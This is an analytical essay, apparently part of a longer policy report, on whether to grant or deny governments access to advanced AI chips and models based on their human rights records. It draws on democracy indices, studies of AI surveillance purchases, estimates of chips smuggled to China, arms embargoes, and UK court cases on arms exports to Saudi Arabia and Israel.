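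In 2025, the United States dropped from 0.75 to 0.57 on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive and the rule of law. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores since 1789 followed a bigger one-year drop. The uncertainty range for the new score, 0.51 to 0.62, is well below the old score. Nord and colleagues report that the country has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, but that its elections have so far held up. Freedom House recorded a smaller decline. The American score had risen a point to 84 in *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025), then fell to 81, the lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002, according to *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). That is level with South Africa (L'Orient Today, 2026).

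| Measure | Latest score for the United States | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, liberal democracy | 0.57 for 2025, 51st of 179 | 0.75 for 2024 |
| V-Dem, elections and basic freedoms | 0.74 for 2025, 46th of 179 | 0.84 for 2024 |
| Freedom House | 81 of 100 for 2025, rated Free | Down 3 in a year and 12 in two decades |
| Global RIghts Project | Grade D, on 2022 data | |
| Human Rights Measurement Initiative | 2025 data | Worse on eight of nine civil and political rights |

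The D grade, which JURIST's *Human rights deteriorated globally in 2024, watchdog reports* (2024) attributes to poor protection of workers and of physical integrity, is based on 2022 data, so the recent decline does not explain it. Clay's article reports that in the Human Rights Scores dataset, which continues Fariss's work, the United States never ranked above 109th in the world on physical integrity between 2010 and 2021. In every year from 2003 it was the worst or second worst of the rich democracies. Freedom House still rated it Free throughout, since a country can hold fair elections and have brutal police and prisons. An allocator can therefore reach almost any verdict on the United States by choosing the right index. It would fail a test that admits only liberal democracies under V-Dem's latest classification, but pass one that admits only countries Freedom House rates Free.

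Clay blames the decline in 2025 partly on immigration agents, who arrested people without warrants and held them incommunicado. The experts he surveyed also considered American airstrikes on boats in the Pacific and Caribbean, which killed at least 123 people that year. The Political Terror Scale's coders would leave those deaths out because they happened abroad.

### What forecasts repression

Good and bad human rights records both tend to last. Freedom House reports that of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free since. This year's score is therefore a good starting point for an allocator predicting next year's. It is much harder to identify which features of a country lead to repression and so would warn of a change.

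In *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression* (2014), Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones tested how well factors such as democracy and wealth predict abuse. Earlier researchers had usually asked whether a factor had a statistically significant relationship with abuse, but with thousands of observations, a factor can pass that test and still be nearly useless for forecasting. Hill and Jones fitted models to part of the data and checked how well they predicted the rest. Few of the factors in the literature improved the predictions much, though some features of legal systems did surprisingly well. Democracy, the favourite explanation, predicted some kinds of repression much better than others, and Hill and Jones thought this was because the definitions overlap. Scholars rate a government as less democratic if it jails its opponents, so the link between low democracy ratings and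 political imprisonment is partly true by definition.

This evidence weakens the case for allocating AI by regime type and slightly strengthens the case for looking at a country's courts instead. But it concerns repression in general rather than misuse of AI. A country's courts might restrain its police without knowing what its intelligence service does with a language model.

A state's restraint at home also does not reliably carry over abroad. Alexander Downes, in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), found that states attack civilians in war mainly out of desperation in long wars of attrition or to conquer and keep territory. Democracies were no less likely than other states to attack civilians, and attrition seemed to push them towards it, since elected leaders want to win without losing too many of their own soldiers. In the First World War, Britain blockaded Germany and kept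 food from German civilians. Britain's treatment of its own citizens would have given little warning of this. For military AI, then, an allocator would learn more from how a state fought its last war, and from the war it expects to fight next, than from a score based only on how it treats its own citizens.

### Facial recognition and its buyers

The clearest case of a government misusing AI is in Xinjiang. The surveillance system there gives people risk scores, and a bad score can lead to detention, as Risse explains in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*. China's poor human rights record would have predicted this, but one case can't show how often such predictions fail.

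Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues studied China more systematically in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They matched records of local unrest with government contracts for facial recognition and found that local authorities bought more of it after unrest. To test whether the systems reduced protest, they used the weather, which affects how many people protest. Weather that usually brought people on to the streets brought out fewer of them in places that had already bought the systems. The contracts also helped the companies that won them develop more software, including for commercial customers.

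These authorities all shared one national human rights record, yet some bought far more than others, and fear of protest helps to explain the difference. Anyone who allocates access by that record alone would miss this. A government with a middling record that is facing a revolt may be a greater risk than one with an awful record and little unrest.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same group, examines sales between countries. China was more likely than other countries to export facial recognition, and autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy it from China. They bought more in years of unrest at home. Purchases of AI from the United States showed no such pattern. Political institutions in the buying countries also tended to deteriorate around the same time, but this does not prove that the cameras caused the decline, because a government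 that is already becoming more repressive might buy cameras for that reason. The study supports the idea that repressive governments want this technology more, but it also suggests that the supplier matters, which a test that considers only the buyer would miss.

Many governments want such technology, however. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that at least 75 of 176 countries used AI for surveillance, including 51 per cent of advanced democracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies. Democracies are richer, which probably explains much of the difference. Feldstein did not measure abuse, and a city can use smart cameras lawfully to manage traffic. Nobody has yet published a comparable count of misuse by governments with good and bad human rights records, for facial recognition or for the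 general-purpose models that governments now want.

### A hundred governments

Without real rates of misuse, invented ones can at least show how a record test behaves. Suppose 100 governments want powerful AI. Twenty have poor records, and 60 per cent of them would misuse it, which makes 12. The other 80 have acceptable records, and 15 per cent of them would misuse it, which also makes 12. An allocator that refuses the 20 stops 12 of the 24 misusers and lets the other 12 through. It also wrongly refuses 8 governments that would have behaved. (This assumes that a government it refuses cannot get AI elsewhere.)

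In this example the record is very informative, since a government with a poor record is four times as likely to misuse AI as one with an acceptable record. Yet half the misusers have acceptable records, because four times as many governments have acceptable records as poor ones. These results would change a good deal with different rates.

| Assumption | Misusers stopped | Misusers let through | Wrongly refused |
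|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of poor-record governments misuse AI, 15% of others | 12 of 24 | 12 | 8 |
| The record is a better guide: 80% and 5% | 16 of 20 | 4 | 4 |
| The record is a worse guide: 30% and 15% | 6 of 18 | 12 | 14 |
| AI tempts more of the others: 60% and 30% | 12 of 36 | 24 | 8 |
| Original rates, but the allocator refuses the 40 worst records | 18 of 24 | 6 | 22 |

For the last row, suppose that 30 per cent of the next 20 governments on the list would misuse AI, and 10 per cent of the remaining 60, which keeps the average for these 80 at 15 per cent. Doubling the number of refusals would then stop 6 more misusers and wrongly refuse 14 more governments. Refusals further down the list would stop even fewer misusers for each government wrongly refused.

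Mistakes in the scores matter much less than the misuse rates, which nobody has measured. If flattering reports get four of the 20 poor-record governments through and the allocator refuses four decent ones in their place, it stops about 10 misusers instead of 12 and wrongly refuses about 10 governments instead of 8.

Counting governments also treats all misuse as equally harmful. If a misuser with a poor record did five times as much damage as another misuser, refusing the 20 would prevent 60 of 72 units of harm (83 per cent), while still catching only half the misusers. That assumption seems fair in at least some cases. A democracy whose police scan a protest without a warrant does something wrong, but the harm is much smaller than that of China's repression in Xinjiang.

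The right decision also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. When the chance of misuse is 60 per cent, refusing makes sense if misuse would do more than two thirds as much harm as wrongly refusing a user who would not misuse the system. At 15 per cent, misuse would have to do nearly six times as much harm. Misuse of a model that reads hospital scans may fall below the first threshold, while misuse of a system that picks dissidents out of a crowd may well exceed the second. An allocator could therefore consistently sell the medical model to a government with a poor record and refuse the surveillance system to one with a good record.

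Suppose the allocator ignores records and checks how all 100 governments use their AI. If its inspectors catch half of the misusers and falsely accuse 5 per cent of the rest, it stops 12 misusers and wrongly cuts off about 4 other governments. Refusing the 20 governments with poor records also stops 12 misusers, but inspection wrongly cuts off fewer governments. If the allocator refuses those 20 and inspects the others, it stops 18 misusers and wrongly cuts off about 11 governments. Catching half is optimistic when the chips are in another country, but it may be realistic with a hosted model, where the company sees the traffic.

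### Why AI may weaken the prediction

AI chips run for years and model weights can be kept indefinitely, so both can outlast the government that received them. Nearly half of the 59 countries that Freedom House rated Partly Free in 2005 have since changed category, with 19 dropping to Not Free and 9 rising to Free. Ratings also arrive late. The Human Rights Scores dataset stops at 2021, and anyone allocating access with CIRIGHTS data for 2022 would be judging the United States by a previous administration's conduct. V-Dem and Freedom House now have data for 2025, but the American score on V-Dem's liberal index changed by almost a quarter in a single year, so even a recent score can soon be out of date.

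The scores also describe governments that still needed human enforcers, and this is harder to correct for. A government that wanted to control its people but lacked the staff may have much the same score as one that never wanted to. Only the second can safely be given AI that does the work of those staff.

A government might even improve its record by misusing AI. The physical integrity scores count beatings, arrests and killings, which often happen when police confront a crowd. In the Chinese study, fewer people protested where the authorities had bought facial recognition. If people stay at home because cameras can identify them, the police beat and arrest fewer protesters, and the score improves. V-Dem and Freedom House might notice the loss of free expression, but only if someone in the country could find out about the surveillance and dared to report it. An allocator that relied on the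 Political Terror Scale would see an improvement and might send the government more chips.

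## What denying access achieves and who bears the cost

A government denied access to advanced AI may buy from another seller, download an open-weight model, pay smugglers or rent chips abroad, while hospitals that obey the rules get nothing. Whether denial prevents more harm than it causes depends largely on who can find a substitute and how good it is.

### How far the controls have limited China

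China is the best test case because the United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since October 2022, and analysts have tried to count how many chips got through anyway. They usually count in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling is discovered. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to almost 300,000. In the largest, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China.

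Renting chips was easier because it was mostly legal until November 2026. In one $1.2 billion deal, the Chinese company Tencent got the use of 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips owned by a Japanese cloud provider (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated that Chinese companies rent a total of between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and thought the low end more likely.

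| How China got its computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Bought legally or made at home, to the end of 2025 | About 1.2 million (implied by Epoch AI's figures) |
| Smuggled, to the end of 2025 | About 660,000 |
| Rented abroad, by May 2026 | About 670,000, perhaps far more |

Smuggling and renting together roughly doubled the computing power China had obtained legally. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which works from Chinese demand for AI instead of supply, reaches a similar total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But companies sold about 20 million worldwide from 2022 to 2025, so even with smuggling and renting China had only about an eighth. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records show that 72 per cent ended up in the United States.

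Chinese factories can't fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 because it is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. It also expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's in performance by three to four years through 2030. According to an analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

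Washington has approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). In July, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). This is partly because Beijing rations imports too. Under one reported arrangement, ByteDance and Tencent must keep most of their American-licensed chips outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). So China's shortage is partly its own choice, made while domestic chips take over its market. A government that turns away chips its companies want is unlikely to treat Uyghurs better in order to get more of them.

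### What a shortage of chips prevents

China's best models are much closer to the frontier than one would expect from its stock of chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes this to developers who found ways to get more out of less hardware, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anybody can download the strongest Chinese models, so governments elsewhere that are refused access to other models could run these instead.

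| Tester | Open-weight models tested | Distance behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January, on general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on general ability | About 8 months |
| AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
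| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, on hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ, so the table does not show a trend. AISI measured a narrower gap than in its earlier evaluations. Epoch AI's average was about three months in late 2025, and CAISI's figure is the longest, at less than a year. If these gaps last, refusing a government the best hosted model keeps that level of ability from it for perhaps half a year. That delay can help when a new model is suddenly much better at breaking into networks, because defenders can use the time to repair them. It does little to stop a police force that can already do what it needs with today's open models.

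By a rough calculation, a state could read all its citizens' text messages with few chips. Suppose people in a country of 30 million send an average of 1,000 tokens of text messages a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read, and 1,000 make about 750 words). That is 30 billion tokens a day, or about 350,000 a second. If one chip running a mid-sized open-weight model can read 5,000 tokens a second, 70 chips can read every message. Transcripts of everything people say aloud might be twenty times longer and need 1,400 chips, fewer than the 2,000 that the hypothetical kingdom wants for its hospitals. According to Epoch AI, one black-market vendor told reporters about a single order of 2,000 chips.

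The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad would not cover a job of this size either. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that it requires a licence above 12 million units of processing power, or roughly 2,500 H100s. That threshold makes sense for a rule meant to slow the training of frontier models, which takes tens of thousands of chips.

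Denial therefore works best against the most ambitious uses of AI, such as training a frontier model or running millions of copies of one to do the work of a whole bureaucracy, and worst against the surveillance that human rights monitors already document. *New US Export Controls Need Allied Support* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that the chip controls would curb abuses in China by cutting off key inputs to its surveillance state. But the surveillance system in Xinjiang was running years before the controls began, and more than enough chips leak past them to keep such a system going.

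### What arms embargoes changed

Governments refused weapons to abusive regimes long before they refused them chips, sometimes to weaken the regimes and sometimes to make them behave better. The results have been mixed. When the UN imposed a compulsory arms embargo on South Africa in 1977, the apartheid government expanded its own arms industry and was exporting artillery within a decade. In October 2013 the United States held back jets and tanks from Egypt, where the army had overthrown an elected president and security forces had killed hundreds of protesters. Egypt ordered 24 fighter jets from France in February 2015, and the United States lifted the hold the next month although the repression had not eased.

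Indonesia gave way much faster. In September 1999, as militias allied with its army were devastating East Timor, the United States cut off military ties and arms sales, and international lenders threatened to withhold money. Within days, Indonesia agreed to let in peacekeepers. The lenders' threat probably mattered at least as much as the arms cut-off. The demand was also specific, several outsiders pressed it at once, and Indonesia could meet it without changing its system of government, whereas Egypt's rulers would have had to tolerate an opposition they were determined to crush.

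Switching arms suppliers is also harder than politicians often suggest. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) questions the assumption that partners denied American arms will quickly buy elsewhere. An air force that flies American jets needs American spare parts, and it would have to retrain its pilots and mechanics to switch to another country's jets.

An AI supplier has continuing leverage over a government only when it hosts the model, because the government then needs its service every day. Chips and weights keep working without the seller's help, although the chips fall behind newer ones.

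### Patients, students and the people who defend networks

Denying a government access to AI can also mean denying it to everyone that government rules. Doctors lose a tool for reading scans and students lose a tutor. Banks and hospitals lose help in defending their networks, while the criminals who attack them can use whatever tools they like. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders whom American companies refuse to serve have the same open model as the attackers, but not the better closed ones. Exiled journalists may escape such a ban, but it will still apply to their sources at home, whose phones the government most wants to break into.

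One objection to such a rule is that it punishes a whole population for what its rulers did. This objection applies especially to a test based on human rights records, because the governments that score worst are often the ones their people had least say in choosing and face the greatest risks in opposing. People in a democracy bear more responsibility for their government, but democracies will usually pass the test.

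As defenders of refusal usually reply, denying access to prevent misuse does not punish patients, but their loss still matters even if it is a side effect. If the allocator could prevent the same misuse while supplying the hospitals, it has no good reason to let the patients go without. Stopping a service also differs from never starting it, because a hospital that has reorganised its wards around a hosted model is worse off when the company withdraws it than if it had never had the model.

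A second objection appeals to human rights themselves. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* that Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and that Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights repeats the principle in a treaty. They also discuss the right to development, which the UN declared in 1986 and governments have disputed ever since. If sharing in science is a human right, an allocator that withholds medical AI in the name of human rights is limiting one right to protect others, and should be able to justify doing so.

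The right to share in the benefits of science is weaker as a legal argument than as a moral one. The United States, which controls most of the supply, signed the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights but never ratified it. The right also does not include owning the equipment. Patients share in the benefits if their doctors can use a hosted model, and they would gain nothing extra if their government held the weights. The right belongs to people rather than governments, so an interior ministry cannot invoke it to obtain face-matching software for identifying them. It is therefore a good reason to oppose a blanket refusal of access, but a poor reason to oppose a selective one.

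The harm a refusal does also depends on who can get round it. For a government with a 60 per cent chance of misuse and no other source of AI, refusal makes sense if misuse would do more than two thirds as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Suppose its police can replace 80 per cent of what the allocator refuses, through smugglers and open models, while its hospitals can replace only 40 per cent. Refusal then prevents a fifth of the misuse, but patients still lose three fifths of the benefit, so misuse would have to do more than twice as much harm as a wrongful refusal to justify it. If those percentages are reversed, refusal is justified even if misuse would do only a quarter as much harm. Nobody has measured these percentages. For hardware the first case seems more likely, because secret police can pay smugglers in cash and a hospital with auditors usually can't. For the newest closed models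 the second may well be more likely, since a hospital may be content with last year's model.

### Supplying the hospitals but not the police

An allocator can try to separate the victims from the abusers by selling to hospitals, universities and private companies but not to the police, the army or the intelligence services. This works if a customer can refuse to give the police access and stay in business. Some customers can do so where courts are independent and company owners can sue. The kingdom's hospitals probably can't, because a ministry runs them and the royal family appoints the minister.

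In China, it can be hard to separate commercial customers from the state. The Pentagon lists Tencent and Alibaba as Chinese military companies, yet Washington has approved some chips for both. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. According to the Carnegie Endowment, at least eleven Chinese organisations with links to the state have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. But most of Tencent's and Alibaba's business is ordinary, such as shopping, games and messaging, and refusing them all access would affect hundreds of millions of users. An allocator therefore has to look beyond who the customer is and decide how much ordinary use to block in order to keep computing power from the state.

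Classifying the use instead has its own problems. The US rule on renting exempts recommendation systems, the software that chooses what online shops and social media show their users. The exemption is harmless for shops, but on a social network in a country that censors its press, this software can hide news of a protest. Someone concerned with human rights might worry about that software more than about a model that writes code.

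Inspectors can check where chips are, within limits. According to Epoch AI, reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Such a count can show that chips are missing, but not what the remaining chips are being used for, which is the main worry with the kingdom's hospitals.

Offering a hosted service but not the weights separates legitimate use from misuse better, because the company can still stop misuse when the state controls the customer, for example if police officers upload protest footage through a hospital's account. Small or well-disguised requests may still get through. The company also has to look at what its customers send, so someone has to protect patients' records from the company and dissidents' questions from the government, which may demand the logs. Keeping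 servers and staff outside the country helps protect the dissidents. Chatham House wants restrictions on chips, on the queries people can run and on who may use frontier models through the cloud, because evading all three is much harder than evading one. It adds that the system works only as long as Washington or Beijing, whose companies own most of the infrastructure, is willing to maintain it.

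### "Someone else will sell it"

Suppliers often answer human rights critics by saying that a competitor would make the sale anyway. When Congress voted in 2019 to halt arms deliveries to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the Trump administration replied that others would sell them the arms instead, according to Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth* (2023). Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, calls this the inconsequence argument, because its proponents say the sale makes no morally relevant difference to the victims.

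The argument assumes that another seller can offer equally good and cheap goods. Christensen pointed out that this is often false. It is false at present for the best AI chips, because Huawei makes so few. Suppliers can also make it false by acting together. In 2022 CNAS urged Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chip-making machines, to match the American controls. Both countries restricted exports of these machines in 2023, and Huawei still cannot make chips as dense as Nvidia's. The assumption is usually true for ordinary facial recognition, because many companies sell it and China exports a lot of it.

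The argument that another supplier would step in excuses too much, even when the facts are right. If two companies could each equip the interior ministry, each can truthfully say that the other would have done it. By that reasoning neither did anything wrong, even though one of them sold the police their system. Similarly, a getaway driver still takes part in a robbery if the gang had another driver waiting, and a judge would be unlikely to excuse him for that reason.

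A supplier's duty not to take part in abuse is a reason to refuse the police whatever its competitors do, but not to refuse a hospital, unless the model or chips could end up with the police. If another seller will supply the police, a blanket refusal would still harm patients but might not help dissidents.

*The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines an argument that British politicians have used to defend arms sales to Saudi Arabia, that selling can be permissible and even laudable because it keeps out a worse supplier. This is a better argument than saying that a refusal would make no difference, since it claims that the sale does some good. But the seller must actually replace the rival, and must also restrain the buyer in ways the rival would not. The second condition is hard to meet with weapons that the buyer can use as it likes once they are delivered. A hosted AI model with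 monitoring could meet it, if a state's police would otherwise run an open-weight model where nobody can watch them. The first condition would then be hard to meet, because the police could use the monitored model for paperwork and the open-weight model against dissidents.

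## Human rights criteria in arms export law

Governments have decided for decades whether to sell dangerous equipment to states that abuse people, and many have written a human rights test into law. These laws mostly cover weapons rather than AI, but they come closest to a test of a state's record that officials have applied and judges have examined. Lawmakers must decide how much weight to give a buyer's past conduct, how likely misuse must be before the seller refuses, and who may approve the sale anyway.

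### The tests as written

More than a hundred states have joined the Arms Trade Treaty (2013), which covers eight categories of conventional arms, from battle tanks to rifles, along with their ammunition and parts. Article 6 bans a state outright from approving a sale if it knows at the time that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes. Buyers rarely disclose such plans, so an exporter can usually deny that it knew.

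For the remaining sales, Article 7 requires the exporter to assess whether the buyer could use the arms to commit or facilitate a serious violation of human rights law or of international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and prisoners in war. The exporter must then consider measures that would reduce the risk, and refuse the sale if the risk is still "overriding". An Oxford commentary, *Art.7 Export and Export Assessment*, calls this word contentious. It could mean a very serious risk, or a risk that outweighs the good the weapons might do, since the exporter must also assess their contribution to peace and security. On the second reading, a government could expect some abuses and still approve the sale.

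Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty does not mention the buyer's past conduct, though an exporter could hardly assess the risk of misuse without considering it. Each exporting state makes its own assessment. If it learns something new after approving a sale, the treaty only encourages it to reassess the approval.

The European Union's rules are stricter on paper. Member states have applied eight common criteria since 2008, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025) revised them in April 2025. Under criterion two, a state must refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the equipment to commit or facilitate internal repression or other serious violations of human rights, and a parallel rule covers humanitarian law. Because the test is a clear risk that misuse might happen, an official who thinks misuse fairly unlikely may still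 have to refuse.

Under criterion two of the EU rules, officials must assess the attitude of the buyer's country to human rights principles and the situation there, and look for evidence that the particular buyer has used similar equipment for repression. They must also take special care if UN, EU or Council of Europe bodies have established serious violations in the country, although this does not oblige them to refuse. Ministers cannot openly weigh the risk against jobs, because Article 10 lets states consider their economic interests only if this does not affect the criteria. But each member state judges for itself whether a risk is clear.

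The old rule on humanitarian law covered equipment that a buyer might use "in the commission of" serious violations. The 2025 text adds equipment that would "facilitate" them. This matters for technology because a system that locates a target for somebody else to attack fits the added wording better than the old.

Britain kept most of the European wording after it left the EU. Trevelyan (2021), then trade secretary, set out the current criteria in *Trade Policy Update*. They apply to software and technology as well as goods. She told Parliament that the government would not refuse a licence over a "purely theoretical risk", and that the criteria were "without prejudice" to specific measures that ministers might announce to Parliament. Three years later, ministers relied on the "without prejudice" clause to keep supplying parts for Israel's fighter jets.

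In the United States, Section 502B of the Foreign Assistance Act, which a University of Minnesota library reproduces as *Human rights and security assistance* (1994), bars security assistance to a country whose government "engages in a consistent pattern of gross violations" of human rights. Security assistance includes sales by the US government and licences for private companies to sell arms to foreign armies and police. A record that meets this threshold is enough to trigger the bar, so officials do not have to show that the buyer would misuse the particular items.

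The law does not specify how many violations make a pattern, and in practice the executive decides. The president can also waive the ban by certifying to Congress that "extraordinary circumstances" exist, or lift it after a "significant improvement" in the country's record. Congress can demand a report on a country within 30 days and then vote to end the assistance, but the measure would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Sales and Human Rights* (2025), the executive branch has objected to this power on constitutional grounds.

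Presidents add their own policies. In 2018 the first Trump administration prohibited arms transfers if the US government had "actual knowledge" that the buyer would use them for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Otherwise, human rights were one consideration among several. In 2023 President Biden lowered the threshold, requiring officials to refuse a transfer if such misuse was "more likely than not". President Trump revoked the Biden policy in March 2025 and restored the 2018 policy a month later.

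If officials put the chance that a buyer would commit serious war crimes with a shipment at 30 per cent, a European official would probably have to refuse the sale, since that seems a clear risk. An American official under the Biden policy could have approved it, because the chance was below 50 per cent. Under the 2018 policy, the ban on such sales might not apply even at 90 per cent, although the official would still have to consider the risk.

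| Rule | Role of the buyer's record | What requires refusal | Who can approve anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6 | Evidence of what the seller knows | Knowledge that the buyer would commit atrocities with the arms | Nobody |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | Not mentioned, but relevant to the risk | An "overriding" risk, after safeguards | Nobody, but the exporter interprets "overriding" |
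| EU criterion two | Officials must assess it | A clear risk that the buyer might misuse the items | Nobody, but each state judges the risk |
| UK criteria | Officials must assess it | A clear risk that the buyer might misuse the items | Ministers, through a measure announced to Parliament |
| US section 502B | Decides the matter | A consistent pattern of gross violations | The president, in "extraordinary circumstances" |
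| US policy of 2018, now back in force | One consideration among several | "Actual knowledge" of intended atrocities | The president, who can rewrite the policy |

Section 502B might cover the hypothetical kingdom that jails its critics, depending on whether they get a trial. The section's definition of gross violations includes prolonged detention without charges and trial. If the kingdom holds critics for years without trial, it probably meets the definition. If it convicts them in very short trials, its lawyers can argue that it doesn't, although the definition also covers other flagrant denials of liberty.

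### Saudi air strikes in Yemen

In March 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing Yemen to support its government against the Houthi rebels. Britain kept licensing arms for the Saudi air force. Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, sued, arguing there was a clear risk of serious violations of humanitarian law. It lost in the High Court in 2017 and appealed.

The central issue in the case was what officials had done with the evidence of past strikes. The Ministry of Defence kept a database of alleged incidents, called the Tracker, which at first had a column headed "IHL breach?" (IHL is international humanitarian law). Nobody ever filled it in, and officials removed it in about July 2016 without recording why. Ministers' answers in Parliament also changed. On 12 February 2016 a junior foreign minister wrote, "We have assessed that there has not been a breach".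 Twelve days later he wrote, "We have not assessed that there has been a breach", which left open whether any assessment had been made.

The British government argued that an exporting state is not a court and that, because it was not fighting in Yemen, it could not know what a Saudi commander had known when choosing a target. It relied instead on its close contacts with the Saudi military, the training it had given Saudi forces and their assurances. In *Campaign Against the Arms Trade v Secretary of State for International Trade* (2019), the Court of Appeal accepted that officials could not reach a view on the legality of every strike, but wrote that "At least the attempt had to be made." It held that failing to make that attempt was irrational and therefore unlawful.

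The judges' reasoning applies to any test that uses the past to predict the future. Without deciding whether earlier strikes had broken the law, the government could not tell whether its training and the Saudi assurances were working. If violations had continued despite them, ministers would have had good reason to expect more. But the Court of Appeal also stressed that ministers could find past violations and still decide that the incidents were isolated and that future sales carried no clear risk.

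The government had to stop issuing new licences for arms that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen until it had completed a review. A panel that included a military lawyer and an airman examined each credible allegation and judged whether a breach was possible or unlikely. When assessing the risk, officials treated every possible breach as a real one. They concluded that these were "isolated incidents" that had happened at different times and for different reasons, and the government resumed licensing in July 2020. According to CAAT, the government dropped its Supreme Court appeal once the review was complete. CAAT brought a second case that October.

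In *Campaign Against Arms Trade v SSIT*, Popplewell and Henshaw (2023) dismissed a challenge to UK arms exports to Saudi Arabia. According to their judgment, the Ministry of Defence's Tracker held 486 incidents in October 2019, and officials considered 331 allegations credible, meaning that the alleged event had probably happened. For about half of the credible allegations against Saudi Arabia, officials had too little information to say whether the strike might have been unlawful. In the other half, they classed more than four strikes as unlikely breaches for each one they classed as possible. They therefore found a possible breach in at most about one in ten of the credible allegations against Saudi Arabia.

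These figures depend heavily on the half that officials could not judge. Officials admitted in their own paper that it was difficult, if not impossible, to assess a strike reliably unless the coalition's investigators had reported on it. A buyer that investigates few of its strikes would therefore have more of them classed as "insufficient information", and these do not count as breaches. The judges rejected this objection, partly on secret evidence that the campaigners could not see. That evidence may well have justified the government's view, but outsiders cannot check it.

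The judges also set a demanding test for a pattern. Past breaches could make the government's decision irrational only if they pointed to an underlying weakness that the Saudis had not addressed. A handful of different mistakes among tens of thousands of air strikes did not point to one. CAAT wanted to group the incidents by the rule broken, but the judges thought this too general because most unlawful air strikes break one of the same few rules. But if officials define a pattern narrowly enough, almost any list of incidents will look isolated.

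The government also had to consider the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018. It decided that the killing raised serious concerns but did not show an increased risk in Yemen, because the treatment of dissidents was separate from the conduct of the war. The judges found this assessment "careful and balanced". The assessment is consistent with the research on war, in which states' restraint at home was a poor guide to how they treat foreign civilians. For the export of a surveillance system, the murder of a dissident would be much more relevant than an inaccurate airstrike.

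CAAT decided not to appeal (CAAT, 2024). The courts in the two cases established that a government must examine a buyer's record before it sells arms, but they left ministers wide freedom to interpret it.

### Fighter parts for Israel

In the next case, ministers admitted a clear risk, and the dispute was over an exception. In September 2024 Britain suspended export licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, because the foreign secretary had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law. But ministers exempted parts for the F-35, a combat jet that eight partner nations build and Israel also flies. Dingemans recounted in *Al-Haq v Secretary Of State for Business and Trade* (2025) that the parts go into a global pool of spares for every country that flies the jet. The defence secretary advised that Britain could not keep its parts from Israel without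 disrupting the whole fleet. He added that even a brief disruption would have a "profound impact on international peace and security" and would undermine American confidence in Britain and NATO.

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation that had sued over arms licences for Israel in December 2023, now challenged the exemption. The High Court rejected its case in June 2025. The judges held that they could not decide whether the exports broke the Arms Trade Treaty, the Geneva Conventions or the Genocide Convention, because Parliament had not written the obligations Al-Haq relied on into domestic law. Al-Haq argued that the British criteria brought those obligations into domestic law, since the first criterion requires respect for the country's treaty obligations. The judges replied that ministers had acted outside the criteria when they exempted the F-35 parts, relying on the sentence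 about specific measures.

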